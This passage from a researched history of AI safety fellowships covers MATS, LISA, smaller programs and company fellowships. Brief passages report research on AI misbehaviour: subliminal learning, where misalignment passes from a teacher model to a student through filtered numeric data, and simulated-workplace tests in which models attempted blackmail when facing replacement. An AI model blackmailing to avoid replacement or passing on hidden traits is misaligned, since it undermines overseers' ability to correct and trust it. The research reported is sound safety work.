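"Professional" here describes how a program operates, not how good it is. The signs are permanent paid staff, an office, a legal identity, regular cohorts, formal admissions, research management and published reviews. Research management is staff support that helps participants plan and finish research, separate from the mentor's scientific advice. MATS acquired nearly all of these in about three years.

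| | MATS in summer 2023 | MATS in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A project under another charity | A US charity with a UK subsidiary |
| Research support staff | 5 coaches | 28 research managers |
| Offices | Space beside another organisation's in Berkeley, desks in a shared London office | Berkeley, London and Washington, DC |
| Cohorts | Two a year | Three a year, from autumn 2026 |
| Admissions | Each mentor tested and chose applicants | Central screening, then a choice by mentors |
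| Extension | Four months, usually with outside funding | 6 to 12 months, with a stipend from MATS |

### Leaving Stanford

MATS separated from Stanford during 2023. When Open Philanthropy gave $1.24 million for that summer's cohort, it still described MATS as the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's program. In its next round of grants, worth $2.64 million, Open Philanthropy mentioned only the charities BERI and AI Safety Support. Rocket, Gil and colleagues called the program "formerly SERI MATS" in MATS's review of the summer.

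BERI remained MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024, receiving donations on behalf of MATS, which had no charitable status of its own. MATS then became a charity with its own bylaws, board and whistleblower policy. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists a $3.4 million grant made directly to the new organisation.

MATS remained financially dependent after becoming legally independent. The donations listed in its *Financial Transparency* add up to $6.2 million in cash for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, which makes grants on its advice. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring, and although no university can do that to MATS, its main funder could.

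MATS spent the money mainly on hiring. Its staff list in late 2026 includes a head of people, a security lead and a former chief financial officer of a conservation charity. Many research managers came from outside AI safety. One had analysed data for a baseball team, and another had been a US diplomat for ten years. The board has closer ties to earlier entry programs. Its members include Buck Shlegeris, who designed much of MLAB, and a former FHI research scholar.

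### From coaching to research management

Mentors at MATS often had only an hour or two a week for each scholar, as the program then called its participants. Mentors' endorsements also helped determine who could stay for the extension, so a scholar who was stuck had a reason not to tell their mentor. Arthur, the job candidate at MIRI's 2019 workshop, had faced much the same problem. MATS responded with a team called Scholar Support, whose five coaches did not share what scholars told them with mentors or anyone else who evaluated the scholars.

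In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 scholars met a coach at least once, but ten used half of the coaching hours. Rocket and colleagues asked how large a grant would have been worth as much as the coaching. The median answer was $750, but the average was $3,705, partly because one scholar said $40,000. The coaching therefore seems to have mattered far more to a few scholars than to most. Only 15% of respondents thought their mentor, given the time, could have provided nearly all of the same help.

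The team then decided that confidentiality was too strict, because coaches knew which projects were in trouble but couldn't tell the mentors, and didn't always know when a mentor's plans had changed. From winter 2023–24, coaches worked as research managers, who follow each project and summarise its progress for the mentor if the scholar agrees. In that cohort, the median scholar valued the service at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. No one had to pay these amounts, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that mentors benefited at least as much as scholars.

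Scholars lost some of their privacy in return. They could refuse to let a manager tell others about a problem, although refusing might look bad. MATS kept a separate community manager who handled conflicts and mental health and took no part in evaluation.

By 2026, research managers met most fellows and mentors every week. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a manager in the London office describes the job as helping with job applications, disagreements, sleep and almost everything else except the research. The manager says fellows meet their mentor for 30 minutes a week by default, whereas MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour. If the manager is right, mentor time is scarce even in a program with 100 mentors.

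### What MATS changed after its reviews

MATS's 2023 review was unusually frank for a document that donors would read. Rocket and colleagues expected some scholars never to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and thought MATS could have identified these scholars from their applications. They also reported that about a quarter of scholars had attended none of the four discussions in the introductory course. Some mentors had told scholars to give the course low priority.

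For the next cohort, MATS replaced the course with discussions of AI safety strategy. It planned to cut guest seminars from 23 to between 12 and 16 because attendance had been low. It also hired a company to test applicants' programming skills, which had taken mentors a lot of time.

MATS reduced the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after 35% of the alumni it surveyed said they would have taken part without pay. This freed enough money for about 18 more scholars. MATS acknowledged that the survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because $40 was too little, but the program had many more good applicants than places.

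The MATS extension changed more gradually. In summer 2023, the eight weeks of research gave scholars enough time to start a project but seldom enough to publish it, so they could apply to continue for about four more months. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 applicants, based partly on their mentors' support and partly on whether they had found their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS treated an outside grant as independent evidence that the research was good.

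In 2026 the MATS extension lasted 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, although elsewhere MATS reports that roughly 80% of fellows who apply for one receive it. The MATS job advertisement *Program Manager* describes recent extension cohorts of 70 to 80 people. Extensions this long now overlap with at least one later cohort, so MATS needs managers and offices all year.

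### Choosing 120 people from 2,200

In summer 2023, MATS mentors set their own entrance tests, so anyone applying to several mentors had to take several tests. One mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Another accepted nobody because no application was good enough. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to a later cohort recorded 31 hours of work, with nine interviews in one week, though most people probably spent less.

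MATS first reviewed all applications centrally for summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's internal data, describes three stages:

1. About 2,200 people described their background and chose broad research areas. A language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested which mentors might suit the rest.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications. The 600 or so with the highest scores went on.
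3. These applicants chose particular mentors, who reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

MATS reports 120 fellows that summer and an admissions process with several stages. It also says it selects 4 to 7% of applicants, which fits 120 out of 2,200. MATS doesn't mention a language model in either statement, so that part rests on the unsigned analysis.

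*Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, from the same analysis, gives the formula for applicants who wanted to do experimental research:

score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

Relevance is 1 for research close to what the chosen mentors do, 0.85 for a neighbouring subject and 0.60 for a distant one. If two applicants both get 8 out of 10 for all three kinds of skill, the one with directly relevant research scores 8 and the one from a distant field scores 6.4. The formula therefore made it harder for even very good researchers to enter from an unrelated subject.

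The analysis tested the score by comparing, in effect, applicants whom at least one mentor ranked with applicants whom no mentor ranked. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But low scorers seldom reached a mentor, so they had little chance of being ranked. Among applicants who reached mentors, the figure was 68%, which makes the score useful but far from decisive.

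Fourteen people who failed the second stage still reached mentors through a training program run by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who selects fellows separately. Mentors ranked 57% of them, although the mentor was usually Nanda, who already knew their work. The group is too small and unusual to show how often good people are rejected for low scores, but it does show that a low score doesn't prove someone is unsuitable.

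The programming test did worse. Over three earlier cohorts, applicants with high marks were more likely to get in, but their marks had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated them. One possible reason is that nearly everyone admitted could program well enough, so the remaining differences didn't matter. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. For winter 2027, MATS still gave some applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

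More careful selection has not yet produced visibly better fellows. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, through several changes to admissions. There were no ratings yet for summer 2026. The ratings may be too crude to detect an improvement, because mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate that fellow highly on all of them.

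The clearer benefit is the time saved. Mentors had to consider 600 people instead of 2,200, and according to *Applying to MATS* (2026), most applicants finished the first form in one to two hours. If the analysis is right, a language model reads the applications first, though MATS may disqualify people who use one to write them.

### Shared offices

New programs can rarely afford their own offices, particularly if participants stay for only a few months. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture, a London AI company, $457,380 to support MATS's work in the city (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, 2022). A year later, 16 of the 25 scholars in MATS's extension were working at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that had opened that September. MATS's co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, had helped found LISA.

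LISA's founders argued that researchers working alone in an ordinary rented office are less productive because they can't easily find someone to help with a software problem or spend ten minutes criticising a new idea. All the major AI companies had offices in London, and Britain's immigration rules for researchers were easier than America's. LISA offered desks, meals, visiting speakers and help with visas. It charged long-term residents but let some short-term visitors stay for free.

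This allowed MATS to run a London program with only one employee there, Henry Sleight. He wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the extension "would not have been possible without LISA". Sleight was also on LISA's advisory board, so his opinion isn't independent, but it is hard to see how one person could otherwise have provided an office, meals and events for 16 people.

Other programs used the same building. A LISA strategy document lists MATS, LASR Labs, ARENA, PIBBSS and Pivotal, along with research organisations such as Apollo Research. A bootcamp participant could therefore have lunch with people from a fellowship or a possible employer. LISA also invited 30 fellows from two Cambridge programs to an evening there.

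People who work and eat together may also come to think alike, a worry a CFAR donor raised in 2016. LISA's founders said they would support many research agendas and guard against groupthink. But they planned to rely on an advisory board drawn from member organisations when choosing new members, so existing members would help decide who joined.

MATS later outgrew the arrangement, and by July 2026 it had its own London office in a building managed by Fora. MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026) lists a salary of £55,000 to £80,000 a year for the person running it. LISA remained open and became a registered charity. Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the text of a £1.27 million grant from Open Philanthropy, so LISA and its largest former tenant depended on the same funder.

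### How far did the model spread?

Smaller fellowships adopted the regular cohorts, competitive admissions and paid places, but not always the separate office. The table uses details from Larkin and from Pivotal's announcement, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. The nonprofit Kairos runs SPAR, the main exception to the full-time format.

| Program | Place and length | Support | Work |
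|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | London, 13 weeks | £15,000, food, office space and travel | Small teams take a project from first idea to publication |
| ERA fellowship | Cambridge, 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport and visas | Mentored research on AI safety or governance |
| Pivotal | London, 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000, plus £2,000 for accommodation | Usually a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages |
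| SPAR | Remote and part-time, about three months | Participants can keep a job or continue a degree | Research on a mentor's project |
| Astra Fellowship | Berkeley, five months | $8,400 a month | Moving into full-time safety work or founding an organisation |

LASR Labs has kept AI Safety Camp's small research teams but made the work full-time and paid. Its stipend rose from £11,000 in winter 2026 to £15,000 for the next cohorts. According to LASR Labs, four of its five teams in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or conferences, as did all five in summer 2024. Most of these were only workshop papers, but many AI Safety Camp teams had no papers accepted at all.

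Pivotal gives its fellows desks at LISA. About 70% of its recent fellows continued on paid extensions of up to six months. ERA takes people at any stage of their careers. Constellation, which began as a shared office in Berkeley, now hosts the Astra fellowship. MATS ran a fellowship before it acquired offices.

SPAR suits people who can't leave a job or a degree, and it reaches mentors who can only spare an hour or two a week. Staff also move between these programs. One of MATS's research managers had been a mentor at SPAR, and another a research lead at AI Safety Camp.

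Larkin cites a 2026 guide that gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10% for the selective full-time programs and about 20% for part-time remote ones. The full-time programs are therefore an easy route into the field only for people who are already strong candidates.

### What did participants lose?

Professional programs tend to give newcomers less say over what they work on. Participants chose the topics at the first AI Safety Camp, and FHI's scholars could study almost anything relevant to the long-term future. At MATS in summer 2023, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked from a list or received an assigned project. One would-be applicant, who had no PhD and couldn't program, wanted time to think and write about the nature of intelligence, but most mentors seemed to want people to test very specific hypotheses, and the applicant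 wasn't sure whether to apply.

MATS responds by choosing a wide range of mentors instead of letting every fellow choose a subject freely. It considers whether a mentor's research might open up a new direction, even if the research will probably fail. Some mentors leave the subject open. In summer 2026, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, planned to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week. But he wanted people with both philosophical and mathematical skill, so his flexibility about topics would not have helped every unconventional applicant.

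MATS acknowledged in 2023 that difficult applications would discourage some promising people. It now encourages rejected applicants to try again, which helps those who can wait, and some have got in after many attempts.

Growth can also weaken an organisation's culture. The London research manager liked working at MATS and admired its stated values, which include transparent reasoning and a focus on impact. But the manager thought most or all staff fell short of these values because neither the organisation nor individuals had enough incentive to follow them. MATS encourages staff to criticise it openly, and the manager had sent colleagues a detailed memo of concerns and possible solutions, but did not yet know whether it would change anything.

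The same manager had also received two weeks' paid medical leave after an illness, then worked part-time on full pay. The volunteers who ran the first AI Safety Camp were exhausted and had no such protection, and a program that depends on a few unpaid people can easily end when they get tired.

### From a free retreat to a salaried residency

MIRI's first summer program offered three weeks of teaching, food and lodging to people who had to take time off to attend. The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, employs people for 6 to 24 months. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, residents earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year and get health insurance, a retirement plan and computing with no fixed limit. They can also receive up to $25,000 towards moving, including costs for a partner and children.

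MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. Salaries alone for 30 people would cost between $4.7 million and $8.6 million a year, more than the whole AI safety field spent in 2015. One two-year resident would have more than twice as much time for research as 14 people at a three-week retreat combined.

MIRI sometimes took undergraduates, whereas the Residency's three tracks are all for people who can already work independently. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Bridge track as a way into AI safety for experienced professionals from other fields. The Anchor track is a two-year research post for people who might otherwise do a PhD or a postdoc. Applicants don't need publications or previous work in AI safety, but they need strong evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem. The Incubation track is for founders of new research agendas or organisations.

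The Residency is closer to FHI's Research Scholars Programme in length and freedom, but pays several times the salary. Some FHI scholars had struggled to judge their own progress, even with quarterly reviews. MATS will divide each residency into blocks of about 12 weeks and review the results after each one. MATS's *How it works* says that a panel of MATS staff and advisors will look for evidence of progress and not rely on written updates alone. MATS also calls the advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight", which is hard to reconcile with their place on the panel.

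Regular reviews could help residents notice a failing project early. They could also push residents towards work that produces something to show every 12 weeks, although MATS created the Residency for problems that take years. MATS says it wants residents to take risks and accepts that some projects will miss their original goals. The first residents start in early 2027. An early test of that commitment will be how the panel treats a promising project that has no results after its first block.

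## Why did AI companies start their own fellowships?

AI companies took in newcomers long before any of them ran a safety fellowship. Google began a year-long deep learning residency in 2016 and OpenAI began a scholars program in 2018, both of which taught machine learning in general. Anthropic also had an earlier residency, for which it preferred people who had strong expertise in another technical field and had taught themselves the basics of deep learning. It wanted residents to be open to a full-time job if the residency went well. As background reading, Anthropic suggested earlier work on GPT-3 and on how models improve with size, along with papers on safety and interpretability, so a resident could have ended up either doing safety research or building better models.

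### A pilot for 10 to 15 people

Anthropic announced its first program specifically for safety research in late 2024. *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program* describes a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time for six months under Anthropic's researchers. The suggested topics included making models harder to trick, testing them for dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check). Fellows would choose projects and mentors in March 2025. Anthropic would fund the fellows but not employ them, and it wanted each of them to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end of the program.

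Over the previous year, Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and the company concluded that it could make faster progress on its own safety priorities by supporting talented people who were new to safety research, whatever their previous experience. It also wanted a wider range of perspectives, and believed that many good engineers and researchers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. The pilot was mainly for people in the middle of a technical career. MATS had identified much the same obstacles in 2022, but its organisers had to find mentors elsewhere, while Anthropic could draw on its own researchers.

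### Four months and $3,850 a week

By January 2026, Anthropic's fellowship lasted four months and ran in several cohorts a year. Fellows received $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, a fellow in the United States would receive roughly $67,000 in pay and $60,000 for computing. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month, less than a third of Anthropic's rate, but also provides housing and meals. In London, 13 weeks at Anthropic's rate would come to £30,000, twice what LASR Labs pays for the same period.

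Applicants had to provide references, then pass technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. They had to be fluent in Python but didn't need a PhD or published papers. Constellation, which hosts the Astra fellowship, managed the applications and provided the Berkeley workspace. Fellows could also work in London or remotely, but Anthropic didn't sponsor visas, so they already needed the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Larkin cites an estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be just over 30 people. MATS reports a higher acceptance rate of 4 to 7%.

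Fellows mostly worked with models that anyone could download or use through a public interface. This let Anthropic bring in outsiders without showing them its unreleased systems, and made the fellows' results easier for other researchers to check. It also meant that most fellows could, in principle, have done the same experiments elsewhere with enough money and a good mentor.

The program had taken more than 200 fellows by autumn 2026. Mentors pitched ideas, and each fellow chose one and developed it into a project with the mentor. Anthropic reported that over 65% of fellows had published work from the fellowship, after reporting in January that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The lower figure may not mean that fellows became less productive, because producing a paper is easier than publishing one and recent fellows had less time to do either.

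### How a model can learn to love owls from numbers

In one fellowship project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied whether a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to the trait. The question matters because developers often train one model on another's output. The project's mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic.

The researchers had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference, which they called subliminal learning. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after they rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model.

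A toy example shows why that would matter. Suppose a model has two weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and learning to love owls raised the teacher's first weight by 0.1. Suppose that when a model writes numbers, its output rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. The teacher's output is then 0.2 higher than the student's.

Training the student to copy the teacher changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04, and the second by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. The student's first weight has moved towards the value that gave the teacher its preference for owls, although the training involved only numbers.

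The same holds for a model with billions of weights, as long as the changes are small. If d is the list of changes that made the teacher different and s is the student's first step, multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives

d · s ≥ 0,

so the step never points away from the teacher. If the student started from a different base model, its first weight might have nothing to do with owls, and copying the teacher's numbers would give it no particular reason to prefer them. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in a real language model. The experiments did show that it can be strong enough to change behaviour, which means a developer can't make a misaligned model's output safe to train on just by deleting the parts that look bad.

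### Was it still a safety program?

In January 2026 Anthropic advertised a separate fellowship in AI security, which ran in partnership with its safety fellowship. Anthropic said that models had become useful for practical cybersecurity and that it wanted more people working on defence. Its model Claude could beat human teams in some competitions and had helped find vulnerabilities in Anthropic's code.

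In March Anthropic still described the purpose of the safety fellowship as accelerating safety research. By June, according to Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the wider program covered safety, security and machine learning. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice from September, lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027:

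- AI safety.
- AI security.
- Machine-learning systems and performance.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Economics and policy, at the Anthropic Institute.

Security research reduces risks from AI by helping to prevent misuse. The systems and reinforcement-learning tracks are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning can make a model more honest, but it can also make it better at almost anything else, and more efficient systems help every kind of AI development. Some fellows on these tracks may well do safety research, but an increase in Anthropic fellows no longer means an equal increase in people entering AI safety.

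In October 2026, Anthropic extended its fellowships to experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months from January 2027, at least one and a half times what the technical fellows of early 2026 received. A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases, and an economist might write modelling problems with known answers. Fellows would use Anthropic's internal tools to turn this material into tests of Claude or environments for training it. Better reasoning about policy or ethics could help with AI safety, and Anthropic includes safety among the intended subjects. But the job is to evaluate and improve a commercial model, so the fellowship is a borderline case of an entry program into AI safety research.

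### Half a million dollars a year

The Anthropic Residency is for people much further on in their careers, such as professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and very senior engineers. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) reproduces a London listing from October 28, and applications closed on November 22. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-week placement would pay $40,000 to $58,000. The MATS Residency pays much less but can last four times as long.

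Residents don't need a background in machine learning. Each gets a mentor, time for private study, a computing budget and access to the most capable models available. Possible mentors include Evan Hubinger, who was the only mentor in the 2021 MATS pilot and now leads a team at Anthropic.

Anthropic justified the Residency by arguing that as models improve, it becomes more important for researchers to choose worthwhile problems and plan a line of work around them. In its view, leaders in other quantitative fields are often already good at this, so they mainly need to learn about frontier AI. Anthropic pointed out that many senior machine learning researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

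Some evidence for the first part of this argument came from an Anthropic fellow. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team estimated that human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

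So in August 2026 people still had better judgement than at least one very capable model, by the standards of other people in the field. But 77% is not very high for experts who had discussed their differences and dropped the cases they were unsure about, which suggests that even insiders often disagree about which safety research is worth doing. The test also gives little evidence about whether a good physicist would choose well in a new field, where they might struggle to judge even their own work, as some of FHI's scholars did.

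The Residency's design also fits its stated reason only loosely. Residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, which Anthropic will match to their background and interests. If senior people are valuable because they can choose a problem, residents will have little chance to use that ability at the start. They may use it more later, since Anthropic hopes every resident will be able to continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

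### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, and its priorities include evaluations, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. OpenAI welcomed social scientists as well as computer scientists, and expected each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Fellows can work at Constellation in Berkeley, which also hosts Anthropic's fellows.

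| Program | Intended for | Length | Pay | Models and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, early 2026 | Technical people, with or without research experience | Four months | $3,850 a week | Mostly open models and public interfaces |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | Experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law | Four months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Frontier models and internal tools |
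| Anthropic Residency | Established technical leaders | Six weeks to six months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year | Frontier models |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | Nearly five months | A monthly stipend | Public interface credits, with no access to internal systems |

In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind and several partners offered outside researchers up to $10 million in grants to study the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. A grant supports someone who already has a research proposal, whereas a fellowship can help a newcomer develop one. Google DeepMind also supported fellowships in other sciences. Its academic fellows at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics centre near Cambridge, can have DeepMind mentors but choose their own research.

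The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, mainly offered jobs and grants. In *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI promises staff access to several companies' models before release, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its fellows. In October 2026, *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed staff posts, such as a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks, and invited expressions of interest in others. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international coalition that offered outside researchers up to £1 million for alignment research. That call had closed by late 2026, and AISI thought a similar one was unlikely that year. Another scheme, the Challenge Fund, let shortlisted applicants improve their proposals with help from AISI staff.

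Newcomers could still work with AISI through other organisations. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* reports that AISI and other organisations submitted projects for fellows in summer 2026. Staff from AISI and Google DeepMind also mentored in the Pivotal fellowship, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. For an organisation with only a few mentors to spare, contributing to another group's fellowship is much easier than running admissions, finding desks and paying stipends.

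### Recruits, research or a larger field?

Recruitment was probably Anthropic's main reason for starting its program. In its 2026 listings, Anthropic looked for fellows interested in a full-time job there. It didn't promise offers, but said that doing well could show that someone was a good fit. More than a third of past fellows went on to join the company. MIRI had also used its workshops to recruit, but it had only a few days to judge a candidate, while Anthropic has four months. Fellows Anthropic doesn't hire should still leave with a research project and a mentor who knows their work.

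The fellows' research also gives a company good reason to pay for fellowships, even if it hires none of them. Two hundred fellows working for four months each provide about 67 years of full-time research, on questions that Anthropic's researchers have proposed. One fellow developed a method that can block a whole class of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls the method a key component of the protections it used when it released models under ASL-3, one of its stricter safety standards.

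Anthropic also says that it wants to expand the field, and some of the fellows' work has helped people elsewhere. Fellows released software that traces some of the steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and outside researchers can use it on supported models. Anthropic reports that many former fellows do safety work at other organisations, but gives no number. If expanding the field were the main purpose, though, Anthropic would probably put less emphasis on fellows wanting to work there, and might help with visas, as MATS does.

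OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, because its first fellows hadn't finished by December 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI described the aim as supporting independent research and developing the next generation of talent, and didn't mention jobs at the company.

### Who chooses the questions?

The timing of OpenAI's announcement drew criticism. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* discussed it alongside an investigation by journalists who had asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers working on existential safety. A company representative had replied that existential safety was "not, like, a thing." Ronan Farrow, one of the journalists, pointed out the timing on social media.

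The Next Web also listed the safety teams that OpenAI had closed. In 2023 the company promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, two months before it announced the fellowship. By then Leike was a possible mentor for Anthropic's fellows.

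The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI meant the fellowship as a distraction, and a program with an outside host and company mentors probably took some planning. The team closures are more serious, because fellows without access to internal systems can't replace a safety team. They can do valuable research, but they can't examine a model before the company releases it, and they have little influence over whether it should.

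The broader worry is that companies will decide what newcomers study and then hire the best of them. Anthropic's mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities. Mentors at MATS often do the same, so fellows outside companies can also have little say over their subject. But a company also sells the systems its fellows study, so a mentor there is unlikely to propose a project on whether the company should stop training larger models. The conflict of interest is most obvious in the economics and policy track, where fellows may study rules that would apply to the company paying them.

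Publication is a partial answer. Anthropic wants each project to lead to a public output, and it has published results that reflect badly on the industry. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated workplaces where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from across the industry behaved harmfully, including by attempting blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. A company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to have chosen that experiment. But readers of the published papers can't know which questions nobody proposed.

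Supporters can also argue that fellows learn from people they couldn't easily reach otherwise. This argument was stronger when few experienced researchers supervised newcomers. By 2026, company researchers were also mentoring in independent programs, so newcomers could work with them without joining a company fellowship. The company programs still have more money per person, and the Residency also offers access to frontier models.

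The pay strengthens the concern that company fellowships draw researchers away from independent oversight. A fellow who receives $3,850 a week earns at a rate of about $200,000 a year before having a permanent job, which few charities or government bodies are likely to match. People who join Anthropic's safety teams still do safety research, and they may have more influence on how it builds its models than they would from outside. But they are no longer available to work for an independent evaluator or a regulator, which need people who can check the companies' claims.

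Companies can pay for research without controlling it. Google DeepMind already lets its academic fellows in genomics study whatever they like. A safety fellowship on the same terms would give the company less direct help with its own problems, but fellows could ask questions the company would rather avoid.

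## How many people took part, and how fast did numbers grow?

MIRI's summer program had 14 participants in 2016. By 2026, BlueDot Impact reported having trained more than 10,000 people. These figures are hardly comparable, because programs differ widely in the time they require. A BlueDot technical course takes 30 hours, while a 12-week MATS fellowship takes 480 hours at the expected 40 hours a week, which is 16 times as long. A combined headcount would consist almost entirely of course participants.

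The table therefore separates full-time programs of at least two weeks from programs that are shorter or part-time. A question mark means a program ran but its number of participants is missing. "Planned" marks an organiser's target, which the program may not have met. MATS's winter cohorts appear under the year they finished.

| Year | Full-time, two weeks or longer | Part-time or shorter |
|---|---|---|
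| 2015 | MIRI summer program: at least 14 | MIRI introductory workshops: 30 to 42 places |
| 2016 | MIRI summer program: 14 | |
| 2017 | MIRI summer program: ?; CHAI interns: at least 9 over 2017 and 2018 | |
| 2018 | MIRI summer program: 20 to 24 planned; FHI research scholars: 9, then 10 in the next round | AIRCS workshops: about 120 places; AI Safety Camp: 21 in April, ? in October |
| 2019 | MIRI summer program: ? | AIRCS workshops: about 135 places |
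| 2020 | FHI summer fellows: 27; CHAI interns: 8 | AIRCS workshops: ? |
| 2021 | CHAI interns: 13 | AGI Safety Fundamentals: 10, then 168; MATS trial: 5; AI Safety Camp: ? |
| 2022 | MATS: 31; MLAB: 28, then about 40 planned; ML Safety Scholars: about 104; PIBBSS: ? | AGI Safety Fundamentals: 342 offers |
| 2023 | MATS: 58 and 60; REMIX: 30 to 50 planned | BlueDot Impact: ?; AI Safety Camp: ? |
| 2024 | MATS: 63 and about 90; PIBBSS: ?; Astra: ? | AI Safety Camp: 159; BlueDot Impact: ? |
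| 2025 | MATS: about 80 planned, then 98; Anthropic Fellows: 10 to 15 planned for the pilot; GovAI: ? | BlueDot Impact: ? |
| 2026 | MATS: 87, then 120 planned, then ?; Anthropic Fellows: more than 200 since 2025; OpenAI: ? | BlueDot Impact: more than 10,000 since 2022 |

The figures in the later rows are too low because they leave out ARENA, SPAR, ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs. The table also includes few policy programs. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes three months of research by early-career people and by established professionals new to AI governance. The fellowship belongs in the full-time column, but its cohort size is missing.

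The known full-time places rose from 14 in 2016 to about 200 in 2022. About half of the 2022 places were in ML Safety Scholars, an online machine learning course, so the total is not a count of new researchers. Participants' total time grew faster than their number. The 14 people at MIRI's 2016 program spent about 32 weeks there in total. 120 MATS fellows, fewer than nine times as many people, would spend 1,200 to 1,440 weeks, roughly 40 times as long.

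### The MATS series

MATS has the longest run of usable figures. The table also shows its number of mentors and, from summer 2024, the number of people who completed an application.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | ? |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 | ? |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | ? |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | ? |
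| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 planned | ? | ? | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | under 1.8 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 1.2 | 2,210 |

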